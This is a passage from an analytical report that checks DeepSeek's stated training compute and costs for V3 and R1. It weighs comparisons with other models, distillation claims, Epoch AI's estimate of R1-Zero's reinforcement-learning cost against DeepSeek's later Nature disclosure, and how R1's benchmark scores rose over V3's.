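The methods behind the two models are closer to a year apart than to the five months between their releases. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an architecture that had hardly changed since the first two generations. DeepSeek trained V3 in the last months of 2024. If a year of progress brought a fourfold gain, V3's mixture-of-experts design and DeepSeek's other choices would have to cut compute by a further factor of about three. At the 2020 rate of progress, they would have to cut it by a factor of seven, which would be much harder.

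Multiplying the full yearly rate by the full gain from mixtures of experts counts some of the improvement twice, because the yearly rate already averages over all the improvements developers make, including new designs like this one. The calculation works better for Llama than it would for most models, since Meta had deliberately chosen not to use a mixture of experts.

Qwen2.5 72B makes it possible to split the 11.5-fold gap in training compute between Llama 3.1 405B and V3 without guesswork, into steps of 4.9-fold and 2.4-fold. Qwen is a dense model, like Llama, and came out only two months later. It scored 129.1 on Epoch AI's index, level with Llama, using about a fifth of the compute. V3 then scored four points higher than Qwen with 2.4 times less compute.

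On overall scores, most of the gap already existed between two ordinary dense models, Llama and Alibaba's, so neither a mixture of experts nor a hidden cluster is needed to explain it. That leaves the 2.4-fold difference in training compute between Alibaba's model and V3, and V3's four extra points, to be explained. Anyone who thinks V3's ratio to Llama proves deceit should also suspect Alibaba, which reported training on 18 trillion tokens.

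Qwen was much worse than both of the others at predicting text, so it doesn't help show whether V3 scored too well on that measure. Its developers may have chosen training text that prepares a model better for exams than for predicting ordinary prose.

Other pairs of models from Epoch AI give very different rates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, having trained it with roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fifteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B got almost the same score with a seventh of that, which means the compute needed fell nearly fivefold a year. Yet Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months after GPT-4, used almost twice GPT-4's compute and scored only three points higher. At the other extreme, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 137.6 in February 2025. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which scored 140.4 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

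Both OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimates, because OpenAI disclosed neither, and choosing the right two models can produce almost any rate. Still, the differences are far too large for estimation error alone to explain. Developers working at the same time differ in compute efficiency by as much as several years of average progress. Llama 3.1 405B is at the inefficient end, so it is a poor standard for judging whether V3 scored too well for its training compute.

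### What V3's design contributed

Lambert listed five advances in V3 and thought it debatable which had contributed most to what he called its learning efficiency. Two of them, 8-bit arithmetic and custom communication software, let the chips do the same work faster. They help explain V3's GPU-hours, but not why it learned so much from each operation. That leaves the mixture of experts, multi-token prediction and a new form of attention as possible explanations.

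DeepSeek directly measured one of these, multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict the token after next as well as the next one. An extra module makes the second prediction, and DeepSeek can discard it after training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test in which the company trained two mixture-of-experts models, each with and without the module, on the same data. For the larger model, with 229 billion parameters and 540 billion training tokens, adding the module raised the score on HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.3 to 74.0. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 67.5 to 66.6, and text prediction barely changed.

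A second experiment tested a change to the router, which tends to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but the penalty also interferes with learning to predict text. For V3, DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software lowers that number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. This changes which experts the router picks, but not how much weight each one's output gets. On the larger test model, replacing the penalty with this method raised HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3 and GSM8K from 70.7 to 74.5, while MMLU again dropped by about a point.

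Single benchmark results are noisy, and both experiments used much less data than V3. The results do fit V3's pattern against Llama, with a clear advantage in code and mathematics and almost none in text prediction. It would be hard to convert them into a compute multiplier, though, because a method that adds nine points on one test and subtracts one on another has no single effect size.

The evidence on attention is weaker. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. In experiments for the earlier V2 model, DeepSeek found that this method also performed better than other memory-saving methods. Epoch AI thought it might have contributed to V3's quality but was unsure how far to trust the results. Lambert said the compression could reduce performance.

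The mixture of experts matters most, because it accounts for almost the whole difference in operations. Lambert's institute, Ai2, had found with its own OLMoE models that such designs performed better for the same training compute. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, are larger mixture-of-experts models. Both have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Maverick scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index and Scout 130.5, although Maverick was trained with about half as much compute (2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 4.1 × 10²⁴).

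This is close to a controlled comparison, with the same developer, the same month and the same number of active parameters. It suggests that adding many rarely used parameters can help a model at least as much as doubling its compute. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, and Meta may have given the models different data, so the factor is rough. DeepSeek's results for its V2 base model hint at the same effect. With 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, V2 predicted text better than Qwen2.5 72B, even though Qwen was much better at exams.

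A mixture-of-experts design does not guarantee a high score for the training compute. The French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, used the same general approach with perhaps 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 121.1, twelve points below V3. Any gain DeepSeek made came from a good version of the design together with better data and training.

### Later models with similar compute

If V3's compute was too small for its scores, other developers should have struggled to match those scores with the same amount. Several had tried by the end of 2025. The table shows models that used between two-thirds and one and a half times V3's compute, including two from before V3. The compute figures and ECI scores are from Epoch AI.

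| Model | Developer | Released | Compute, in 10²⁴ FLOP | ECI score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | April 2024 | 2.3 | 121.1 | No |
| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 3.0 | 125.4 | No |
| V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.0 | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March 2025 | 2.3 | 131.1 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 | 133.0 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 | 130.5 | No |
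| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 | 140.4 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.6 | Yes |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | September 2025 | 4.4 | 141.0 | Yes |

V3's improvement looks ordinary beside the models released before and after it, though three models are too few to establish a trend. In December 2024, V3 scored 7.7 points higher than Qwen2 72B, which was 202 days older and had used almost as much compute, so the surprise at V3 was understandable. But 198 days later, Kimi K2 beat V3 by 7.4 points with slightly less compute than V3.

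Meta's case is even more persuasive, because V3's compute had looked suspiciously low next to that of Meta's own 405B model. Lambert had predicted in Interconnects that Meta would move to a mixture of experts for Llama 4, and it did. Llama 4 Maverick matched V3's score with two-thirds of V3's compute. It also beat the 405B model with a seventeenth of that model's compute, less than nine months after its release. That Meta could improve on its own model by this much suggests that the 11-fold gap between DeepSeek and Meta is weak evidence of cheating.

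Meta trained Llama 4 with the help of a still larger model, Behemoth, whose compute is not in the table. Maverick's figure therefore covers only the final run, as V3's does.

Scout and Gemma 3 scored lower than V3, even though Scout used a quarter more compute than DeepSeek reported for V3. That much compute therefore did not guarantee V3's performance even in 2025, but the gaps are only two or three points, within the uncertainty of the scores.

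The reasoning models are a less direct test. gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.6 write out long chains of working before they answer, which raises their scores in a way that has little to do with pretraining, so it would be fairer to compare them with R1. Zhipu's earlier GLM-4.5 used the same compute as GLM-4.6 but has no score on the index. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored 149.7, but it used three times as much compute as V3, so its score is little evidence of what was possible with V3's compute.

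All of these developers could read DeepSeek's technical report before they finished their models, and some surely learned from it. That does not weaken the test much, because the later models still show that the compute was enough for anyone who knew the methods, and DeepSeek knew its own methods in 2024. A more serious weakness is that most of the compute figures, including V3's, rely on token counts that the developers supplied, and every developer likes to look efficient. But for the sceptics' inference to hold, Meta, Google and Moonshot would all have had to understate their training in the same way, and Meta and Google were competing with DeepSeek at the time.

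None of this confirms DeepSeek's figure. Grok-2, which xAI had in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nine times V3's stated compute, and scored two points below V3. Had DeepSeek reported a run of that size, V3's scores would have seemed unremarkable. The scores are compatible with the stated figure, double that figure or ten times as much. The larger values look unlikely because of what they would imply about chips and time, and the scores add very little to that argument.

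### Distillation from American models

Some critics instead attributed V3's good scores to distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Anthropic made a similar accusation in 2026. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, a practice OpenAI's terms of service forbid. In January 2025, Amodei declined to take a position on the reports of distillation and assumed for the sake of argument that DeepSeek had trained V3 as it described.

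People often raised distillation alongside the charge of hidden compute, but distillation could make DeepSeek's figure for the final run easier to believe. Training on a token takes the same amount of arithmetic whether ChatGPT or a person wrote it. If text from a stronger model taught V3 more per token, V3 would have needed fewer operations to reach its scores. The accusation still matters because, if true, another company could not expect to get the same result for the same money without a similar source.

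DeepSeek conceded in its reply that the web pages in V3's training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added any intentionally. The training data of every large model from this period almost certainly contains such answers. Lambert noted soon after V3's release that so much ChatGPT output is now on the web that deliberate distillation is hard to prove. He also observed that a developer has little reason to filter such text out if it makes the model better. Without the training data, outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's claim that it added none intentionally.

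DeepSeek openly described distilling from its own models as well. After pretraining, it fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. It produced the mathematics, coding and logic examples with help from an internal version of R1. For writing and simple questions, it used its older V2.5 model and had people check the answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows that adding the R1 material to V2.5's training raised its score on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2, and its score on a coding test from 31.1 to 37.4. The answers to the maths problems also became twice as long.

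The finished V3 scored 90.2 on MATH-500, compared with 73.8 for Llama 3.1 405B. If the R1 material helped V3 about as much as it helped V2.5, it accounts for roughly half of that lead. Comparisons of finished chatbots therefore exaggerate how much V3 gained from pretraining, which is another reason to compare the base models instead.

Distillation during fine-tuning cannot have affected the base model, which was already ahead of Llama's in mathematics and coding. OpenAI's outputs could explain that lead only if they were in the pretraining data, deliberately or not. This is possible, because DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after Meta stopped collecting text for Llama. In the meantime, many more chatbot answers had appeared on the web, including many solutions to the kind of problem that benchmarks contain.

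Microsoft released Phi-4 two weeks before V3, and built much of its training data from text that other models had generated. Phi-4 was trained with 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of V3's compute, and scored 131.0 on Epoch AI's index, two points above Llama 3.1 405B. So a developer with good synthetic data could have trained a model that scored close to V3 with the same compute or less.

Distillation explains less of V3's performance on text prediction than on the other tests. The text collection DeepSeek used for that test dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so training on chatbot answers should do little to help a model predict it. V3's very large number of parameters is a more natural explanation for how close it came to Llama there. Unreported training data would be another, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

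## The cost of R1's reinforcement learning: early estimates and the later disclosure

R1 started from V3's base model, so its full training cost is V3's pretraining cost plus the cost of the training that followed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released in January, described this later training but gave no GPU-hours, operation count or price for it. Epoch AI used details in the paper to estimate that it cost about $1 million, while others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding a much larger cost. In September, DeepSeek published its own figure in *Nature* of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Developers rarely disclose a number after outsiders have estimated it, so R1 is an unusual chance to check such estimates.

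### How the reinforcement learning worked

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

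Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets four of 16 answers right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These advantages determine how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. DeepSeek limited how far a single update could change the model and penalized it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

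If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the work for Nature, made this point in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method needs a base model that already gets some answers right, which is one reason R1's reinforcement learning could be cheap once the expensive work on V3 was done.

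R1-Zero solved problems well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on several thousand examples, including cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept the correct answers, and fine-tuned V3's base model again on about 800,000 examples.
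4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests.

R1-Zero is therefore a separate model from R1, but DeepSeek used its answers to make R1, so its cost belongs in the total.

### The January estimate

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, so the compute depends mainly on how many answers it writes and how long they are. Epoch AI estimated R1-Zero's training compute as:

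8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 operations

The product is about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI gave as 6.1 × 10²³. Epoch AI took the number of steps and the average answer length from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The calculation uses eight operations instead of the six in the usual rule for pretraining, because V3's memory-saving attention requires extra arithmetic when the model writes long answers.

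DeepSeek's first paper did not state the number of questions or answers per step. Epoch AI took both numbers from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, and called them the biggest source of uncertainty. It thought the true number of questions could easily be 512, which would halve the estimate.

The result was a little under a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. If the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining, R1-Zero would have taken roughly 500,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million. Epoch AI compared this cost with DeepSeek's prices for generated text. The formula implies that the model generated about two trillion tokens, which would have cost customers $2.2 million at V3's normal price of $1.10 per million tokens, or $600,000 at the discounted price DeepSeek was then offering.

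R1's own reinforcement learning added to this cost. Epoch AI considered doubling its figure to cover that training, but kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3 because it thought the estimate was about as likely to be too high as too low.

Patel and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek had left out R1's compute because the figure "would show that they have more GPUs than their narrative suggests". They argued that reinforcement learning at this scale needs a lot of compute, especially to generate the data used in fine-tuning, but didn't estimate how much. The omission was also weaker evidence than they made it sound, because DeepSeek had left out the batch size and the hardware too.

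### What DeepSeek disclosed in September

The new figures appear in the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that Nature published on 17 September 2025. They are in a table much like the one for V3. According to Heise's *Deepseek-R1*, DeepSeek supplied them as part of the journal's peer review.

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
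|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek wrote that it had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. Multiplying these out gives 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours, which match the table. As with V3, the table leaves out preparatory work, such as trial runs on a smaller model. Adding the table's total to V3's cost gives about $5.9 million for R1, and the work after V3 accounts for only 5 percent of that.

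The press made new mistakes with these numbers. A Reuters story carried by CTV News put the cost at $294,000 but described R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the rest is R1-Zero's 198 hours, which the story left out. The story also set the $294,000 beside a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost well over $100 million, which compares DeepSeek's reinforcement learning with OpenAI's pretraining.

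Some accounts gave the number of chips as 648 because the asterisk dropped out of DeepSeek's "64*8", which meant 64 servers with eight chips each. With 648 chips, 198 hours would come to 128,000 GPU-hours, which does not match the table.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, wrongly stated under its headline that DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000". The article's text correctly explained that the $294,000 came in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

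If the table is accurate, Patel and colleagues were wrong about why DeepSeek had withheld the figure. R1 needed a quarter of the 2,048 chips DeepSeek had already reported using for V3, so publishing the number in January would not have revealed a larger stock of chips. A skeptic could reply that DeepSeek had eight months to choose a convenient figure, so it is worth checking whether the reported hours are plausible for the training they are said to cover.

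### How two large errors almost cancelled

DeepSeek also disclosed the settings Epoch AI had to guess. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives 10,400 training steps for R1-Zero, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 512 answers per step and 5.3 million in total. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per step and 524 million in total, about 100 times the actual total.

Much of this error probably came from the ambiguous phrase "training batch size". *DeepSeekMath* reported a training batch size of 1,024, with 64 answers sampled for each question. Epoch AI took this to mean 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. The R1 paper, however, counts the batch in answers, so 32 questions with 16 answers each make a batch of 512. If DeepSeek counted the same way in 2024, the earlier batch was only 16 questions with 64 answers each, and Epoch AI assumed 64 times too many answers per batch.

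Epoch AI's cost estimate of $1 million was only 3.4 times the disclosed total, or five times the cost of R1-Zero alone, even though its compute estimate was off by a factor of 100. Epoch AI had also wrongly assumed that the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining, and this second error partly offset the first.

The size of the second error depends on how long R1-Zero's answers were. Epoch AI estimated from the graph in the first paper that they averaged about 4,000 tokens over the training run and reached about 8,000 by the end. The true average is probably somewhat higher than 4,000, because DeepSeek raised the maximum length after step 8,200 and trained for another 2,200 steps. The fine-tuning data for R1 points to a similar range, with averages of 6,094 tokens for mathematics and 7,436 for code, though DeepSeek had filtered those answers for quality.

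The next table applies Epoch AI's formula to DeepSeek's settings and divides the result by R1-Zero's 101,376 GPU-hours. These calculations are new and do not appear in the DeepSeek or Epoch AI works described here.

| Average answer length | Tokens written | Training compute | Operations per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 17 trillion | 1.7% |
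| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 35 trillion | 3.5% |
| 12,000 tokens | 64 billion | 1.9 × 10²² FLOP | 52 trillion | 5.2% |

The formula leaves out the work of running the reference copy over every answer. It also leaves out a second pass over each answer that DeepSeek's training software may have made before updating the model. Counting both would raise the estimates of compute and utilisation by about half. Even then, the chips probably did useful arithmetic at no more than about 5 percent of their 16-bit peak, compared with 35 percent in V3's pretraining.

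With 4,000-token answers, Epoch AI overestimated the number of operations by a factor of about 100 and the speed of the chips by a factor of 20. GPU-hours are operations divided by speed, so the two errors partly cancelled, leaving the fivefold error in GPU-hours. Correcting only one of them would have made the estimate worse. R1-Zero would have seemed to cost about $10,000 if Epoch AI had corrected the number of answers but kept pretraining's speed, and $20 million if it had corrected only the speed.

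Epoch AI had calculated that R1-Zero would take as much GPU time as V3 only if the chips ran five times less efficiently than in pretraining, and it called utilisation that low "unrealistic". The disclosed settings imply that the chips ran 10 to 20 times less efficiently, but R1-Zero was still cheap because its training generated so few answers.

### Why the chips were so slow

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its answers one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. The calculations for a single token are too small to keep a fast chip busy unless the chip works on many answers at once.

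Under DeepSeek's settings, the model wrote 8,192 answers in each round, or 16 per chip, and these were split into 16 batches, one for each training step. The 10,400 steps therefore took 650 rounds, averaging about 18 minutes each. Epoch AI quoted a speed of 50 tokens a second for DeepSeek's public service. At that speed, a 30,000-token answer would take ten minutes, so a few very long answers could hold up a round while chips that had finished theirs did little.

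The software also worked in phases, generating the answers, then running the reference model, then training. After each phase, it moved the models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. DeepSeek tried to reduce the waiting, for instance by using V3's multi-token prediction module to speed up the longest answers and by checking results while other work was running.

Later work suggests that this kind of waiting wastes a lot of chip time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of organising the process on a model with 8 billion parameters. In one, some chips generated answers continuously while others trained the model and sent them each update. This method reached about the same final performance as the other with much less compute, because the chips spent less time idle.

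The low utilisation also makes the reinforcement learning stage look larger, relative to pretraining, in GPU-hours than in operations. Khatri and colleagues wrote that R1-Zero used 3.75 percent of V3's pretraining compute, but that figure is a share of GPU-hours. Measured in operations, R1-Zero used only about 0.2 to 0.4 percent as much as V3's pretraining, assuming answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The choice of measure therefore changes estimates of how a model's abilities relate to its training compute by a factor of ten or more. This is a particular problem for R1, which scored far higher than V3 in mathematics.

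### Whether the disclosed hours are believable

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported are more than enough for the training it described. At $2 per GPU-hour, generating R1-Zero's answers and training on them cost between about $4.70 and $9.50 per million tokens, while DeepSeek sold V3's output for $1.10 per million. If DeepSeek had been trying to make the run look cheap, it could have reported far fewer hours without contradicting its own settings.

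There are few good comparisons from other developers. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, trained Llama 4 Scout for 7,100 steps in about 50,000 GPU-hours, or seven GPU-hours a step. R1-Zero took 9.7, which seems rather low given that V3 has more than twice as many active parameters as Scout and Meta used Nvidia's newer, faster GB200 chips. However, the comparison shows only that DeepSeek's figure is of a normal size, because a step can contain several times more answers in one project than in another, and the answers can be much longer.

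The 5,000 GPU-hours for creating data leave the least slack, and Patel and colleagues had expected this work to need a lot of compute. R1's fine-tuning set contains about 627,000 reasoning examples, totaling roughly 4.1 billion tokens. Producing these in 5,000 GPU-hours means generating 225 tokens a second on each chip. The real speed must have been higher, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and discarded the wrong ones. If it generated four answers for every one it kept, each chip had to produce 900 tokens a second, about 13 percent of its 16-bit peak.

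That is several times R1-Zero's pace, but chips used only to build a dataset can start new answers as soon as they finish old ones, and they never have to stop for training. The figure is plausible if DeepSeek discarded a few answers for each one it kept, and hard to believe if it discarded dozens. Even a tenfold understatement would add only $90,000 to the cost.

The fine-tuning itself has no row in the table. DeepSeek trained on the 800,000 examples two or three times, which would have taken about 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pretraining. The cost was negligible, as Epoch AI had expected.

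These checks are much looser than the ones on V3, because there is no measured speed for the same design to compare with, and hardware utilisation during reinforcement learning can easily vary by a factor of ten. The settings also come from the same document as the hours, so if DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero on three times as many answers and reported a third of the hours, the published numbers would look equally consistent.

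This hardly matters for the wider dispute. Even if R1 had taken three times the disclosed GPU-hours, the total from V3's pretraining through R1 would be only 10 percent higher.

### What Nature's reviewers could check

Nature reported that R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, which gave the $294,000 figure an authority that V3's number had lacked. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the referees by clarifying technical details, describing the kinds of data it had used, adding material on safety and toning down language that made the model sound human. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its methods.

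But reviewers judge what a paper reports. They can ask whether the method makes sense and whether the experiments support the conclusions, and anyone can download R1 and check its scores. The finished model, however, contains no record of the GPU-hours used to train it. Neither Kambhampati nor Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, mentioned inspecting DeepSeek's computer logs or bills in these articles.

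The cost table is also in the supplementary file, which Nature labels "in the format provided by the authors and unedited". Next to the table, DeepSeek gives R1's training time as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four days is 96 hours, which would make the entry 49,000 GPU-hours instead of 41,000.

In exchanges with the referees, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method was good enough without such examples. Those attempts are better evidence for the method than the review is, but they are not evidence for the number of hours.

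DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so nobody can repeat R1-Zero's training exactly and time it. A researcher in AI governance later criticized the paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained why in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic noted that the supplement lists how many mathematics and coding problems DeepSeek used, but not exactly where they came from or how the company collected them. The critique also challenged the paper's claims about cost-efficiency and called for independent audits, in which outsiders could compare a developer's reported hours with its machine records.

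## V3 and R1 compared: how scores rose with little extra compute

DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model, so any difference in their scores must come from the later training or from the way each model produces its answers. By DeepSeek's figures, turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of V3's total. Comparing the two is about as close as released models allow to a controlled experiment on how much scores can change with little extra training compute.

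### The scores side by side

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives scores for both models and for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base model with RL alone.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths for strong high-school students | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests, rated like chess | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
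| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | The same, in Chinese | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
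| IFEval | Following instructions about format | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General answers, judged by another model | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

All the scores except the Codeforces ratings are percentages. DeepSeek estimated that these ratings would place V3 above 59 percent of human contestants and R1 above 96 percent.

R1 got about two-thirds fewer AIME questions wrong than V3, and about half as many LiveCodeBench problems wrong. It made a fifth fewer errors on MMLU and only 7 percent fewer on SimpleQA. R1 scored lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, but the drop may be mostly noise, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had reported a score of 64.8 for V3 on that test, only a point above R1.

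### Why the scores moved so unevenly

DeepSeek's RL questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Nearly all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably tell whether they were correct. The biggest gains came on tests that closely resemble this training. Software repairs take much longer to check, so DeepSeek did little RL on them, and R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on software repair.

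RL is also a poor way to teach facts. The model trains on its own answers, so the only new information is the reward. If the reward is only right or wrong, each answer supplies at most one bit. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers therefore supplied less than a megabyte of new information, which is tiny next to the 14.8 trillion tokens of text used to pretrain V3.

R1's intermediate versions suggest that the five-point gain on SimpleQA is not an exception. *DeepSeek-R1* reports SimpleQA scores of 17.8 after the first fine-tuning and 28.2 after the RL that followed. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the change probably reflects how well the model retrieved facts it had already learned.

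The results by subject on MMLU-Pro fit the explanation less well. R1 gained most in engineering, from 65.0 to 81.1. But its law score also rose, from 55.1 to 66.7, a larger gain than in mathematics, although DeepSeek's description of its RL data mentions no legal questions. Mathematics had less room to improve, since V3 already scored 84.2. Even so, working through a question at length seems to help in subjects very different from those in the RL data.

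R1's large gain on AlpacaEval has a different cause, since no program can check whether an essay is good. For such questions, DeepSeek used a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. DeepSeek added this model for the last 400 steps of R1's final RL stage, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 over that stage.

### What longer answers contributed

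R1 also uses far more computation than an ordinary chatbot to answer a question. DeepSeek tested it on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, generated 711 and solved 24.7 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

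V3 may also have had a lower limit on answer length. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* capped every model's answers at 8,192 tokens, whereas R1 could write up to 32,768. The R1 paper gives the higher limit for all its tests, but its AIME score for V3 matches the one in the V3 report, so DeepSeek may have reused the earlier result.

The most direct evidence that length matters comes from R1-Zero's training. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, the accuracy and length of the answers jumped.

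Extra tokens raise scores much less for a model without reasoning training. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each competition problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens than R1 did but barely improved the result. On AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4. Separate attempts cannot build on each other the way R1 can build on its earlier reasoning when it notices a mistake partway through and goes back.

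Training can also raise scores without making answers much longer. The R1 material that raised V2.5's coding score made its answers on that test only 9 percent longer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer reasoning, using two Anthropic models. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and compared 3.5 with 3.7 both with and without extended reasoning turned on in 3.7. Training and longer reasoning each accounted for roughly half the gain. But even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so some of the gain attributed to training also came from longer outputs.

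The philosopher Toby Ord attributes more of the improvement to output length and argues that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his argument but describes the data on RL scaling as limited.

For R1, the two effects are hard to separate, because the training taught the model to write long answers, which it needs to benefit from the training. But a training-compute figure leaves out the compute used to answer users. At two operations per active parameter per token, an 8,793-token answer takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Generating 10 to 20 million such answers would take as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL.

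### R1-Zero as a cleaner comparison

The gap between V3's and R1's scores understates how much reasoning training adds to the base model. DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 with the help of an internal R1 model (built on V2.5, according to Epoch AI), so V3 already shared some of R1's behavior.

R1-Zero avoids this problem because DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3's base model. Over 10,400 steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9. Taking a vote among several answers raised the final score to 86.7. The released V3 scored 39.2, between the start and end of that run. R1-Zero also cannot have learned to reason from o1's answers on the web, because V3's pretraining data ended in July 2024 and OpenAI released o1 that September.

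R1-Zero improved mostly on hard problems. On the MATH benchmark, it soon got 90 to 95 percent of the problems in the three easiest levels right and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common in its answers. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

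The starting score of 15.6 may understate what the base model could do. A base model often gets no credit for a correct solution because it formats the answer badly, and RL can fix that quickly. The gains were also narrow. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IFEval, 12 points below its base model.

Leaked test questions are another possible explanation, since the AIME 2024 problems were public before V3's pretraining data ended. DeepSeek deleted texts that shared a run of ten words with test questions or solutions, but conceded that this would miss paraphrases, so it also tested the released models on a 2025 AIME exam that came out after their training. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 (75 percent) and V3 averaged 3.3 (22 percent), a wider gap than on the 2024 problems. Fifteen problems are a small sample, but leaked answers cannot explain this result.

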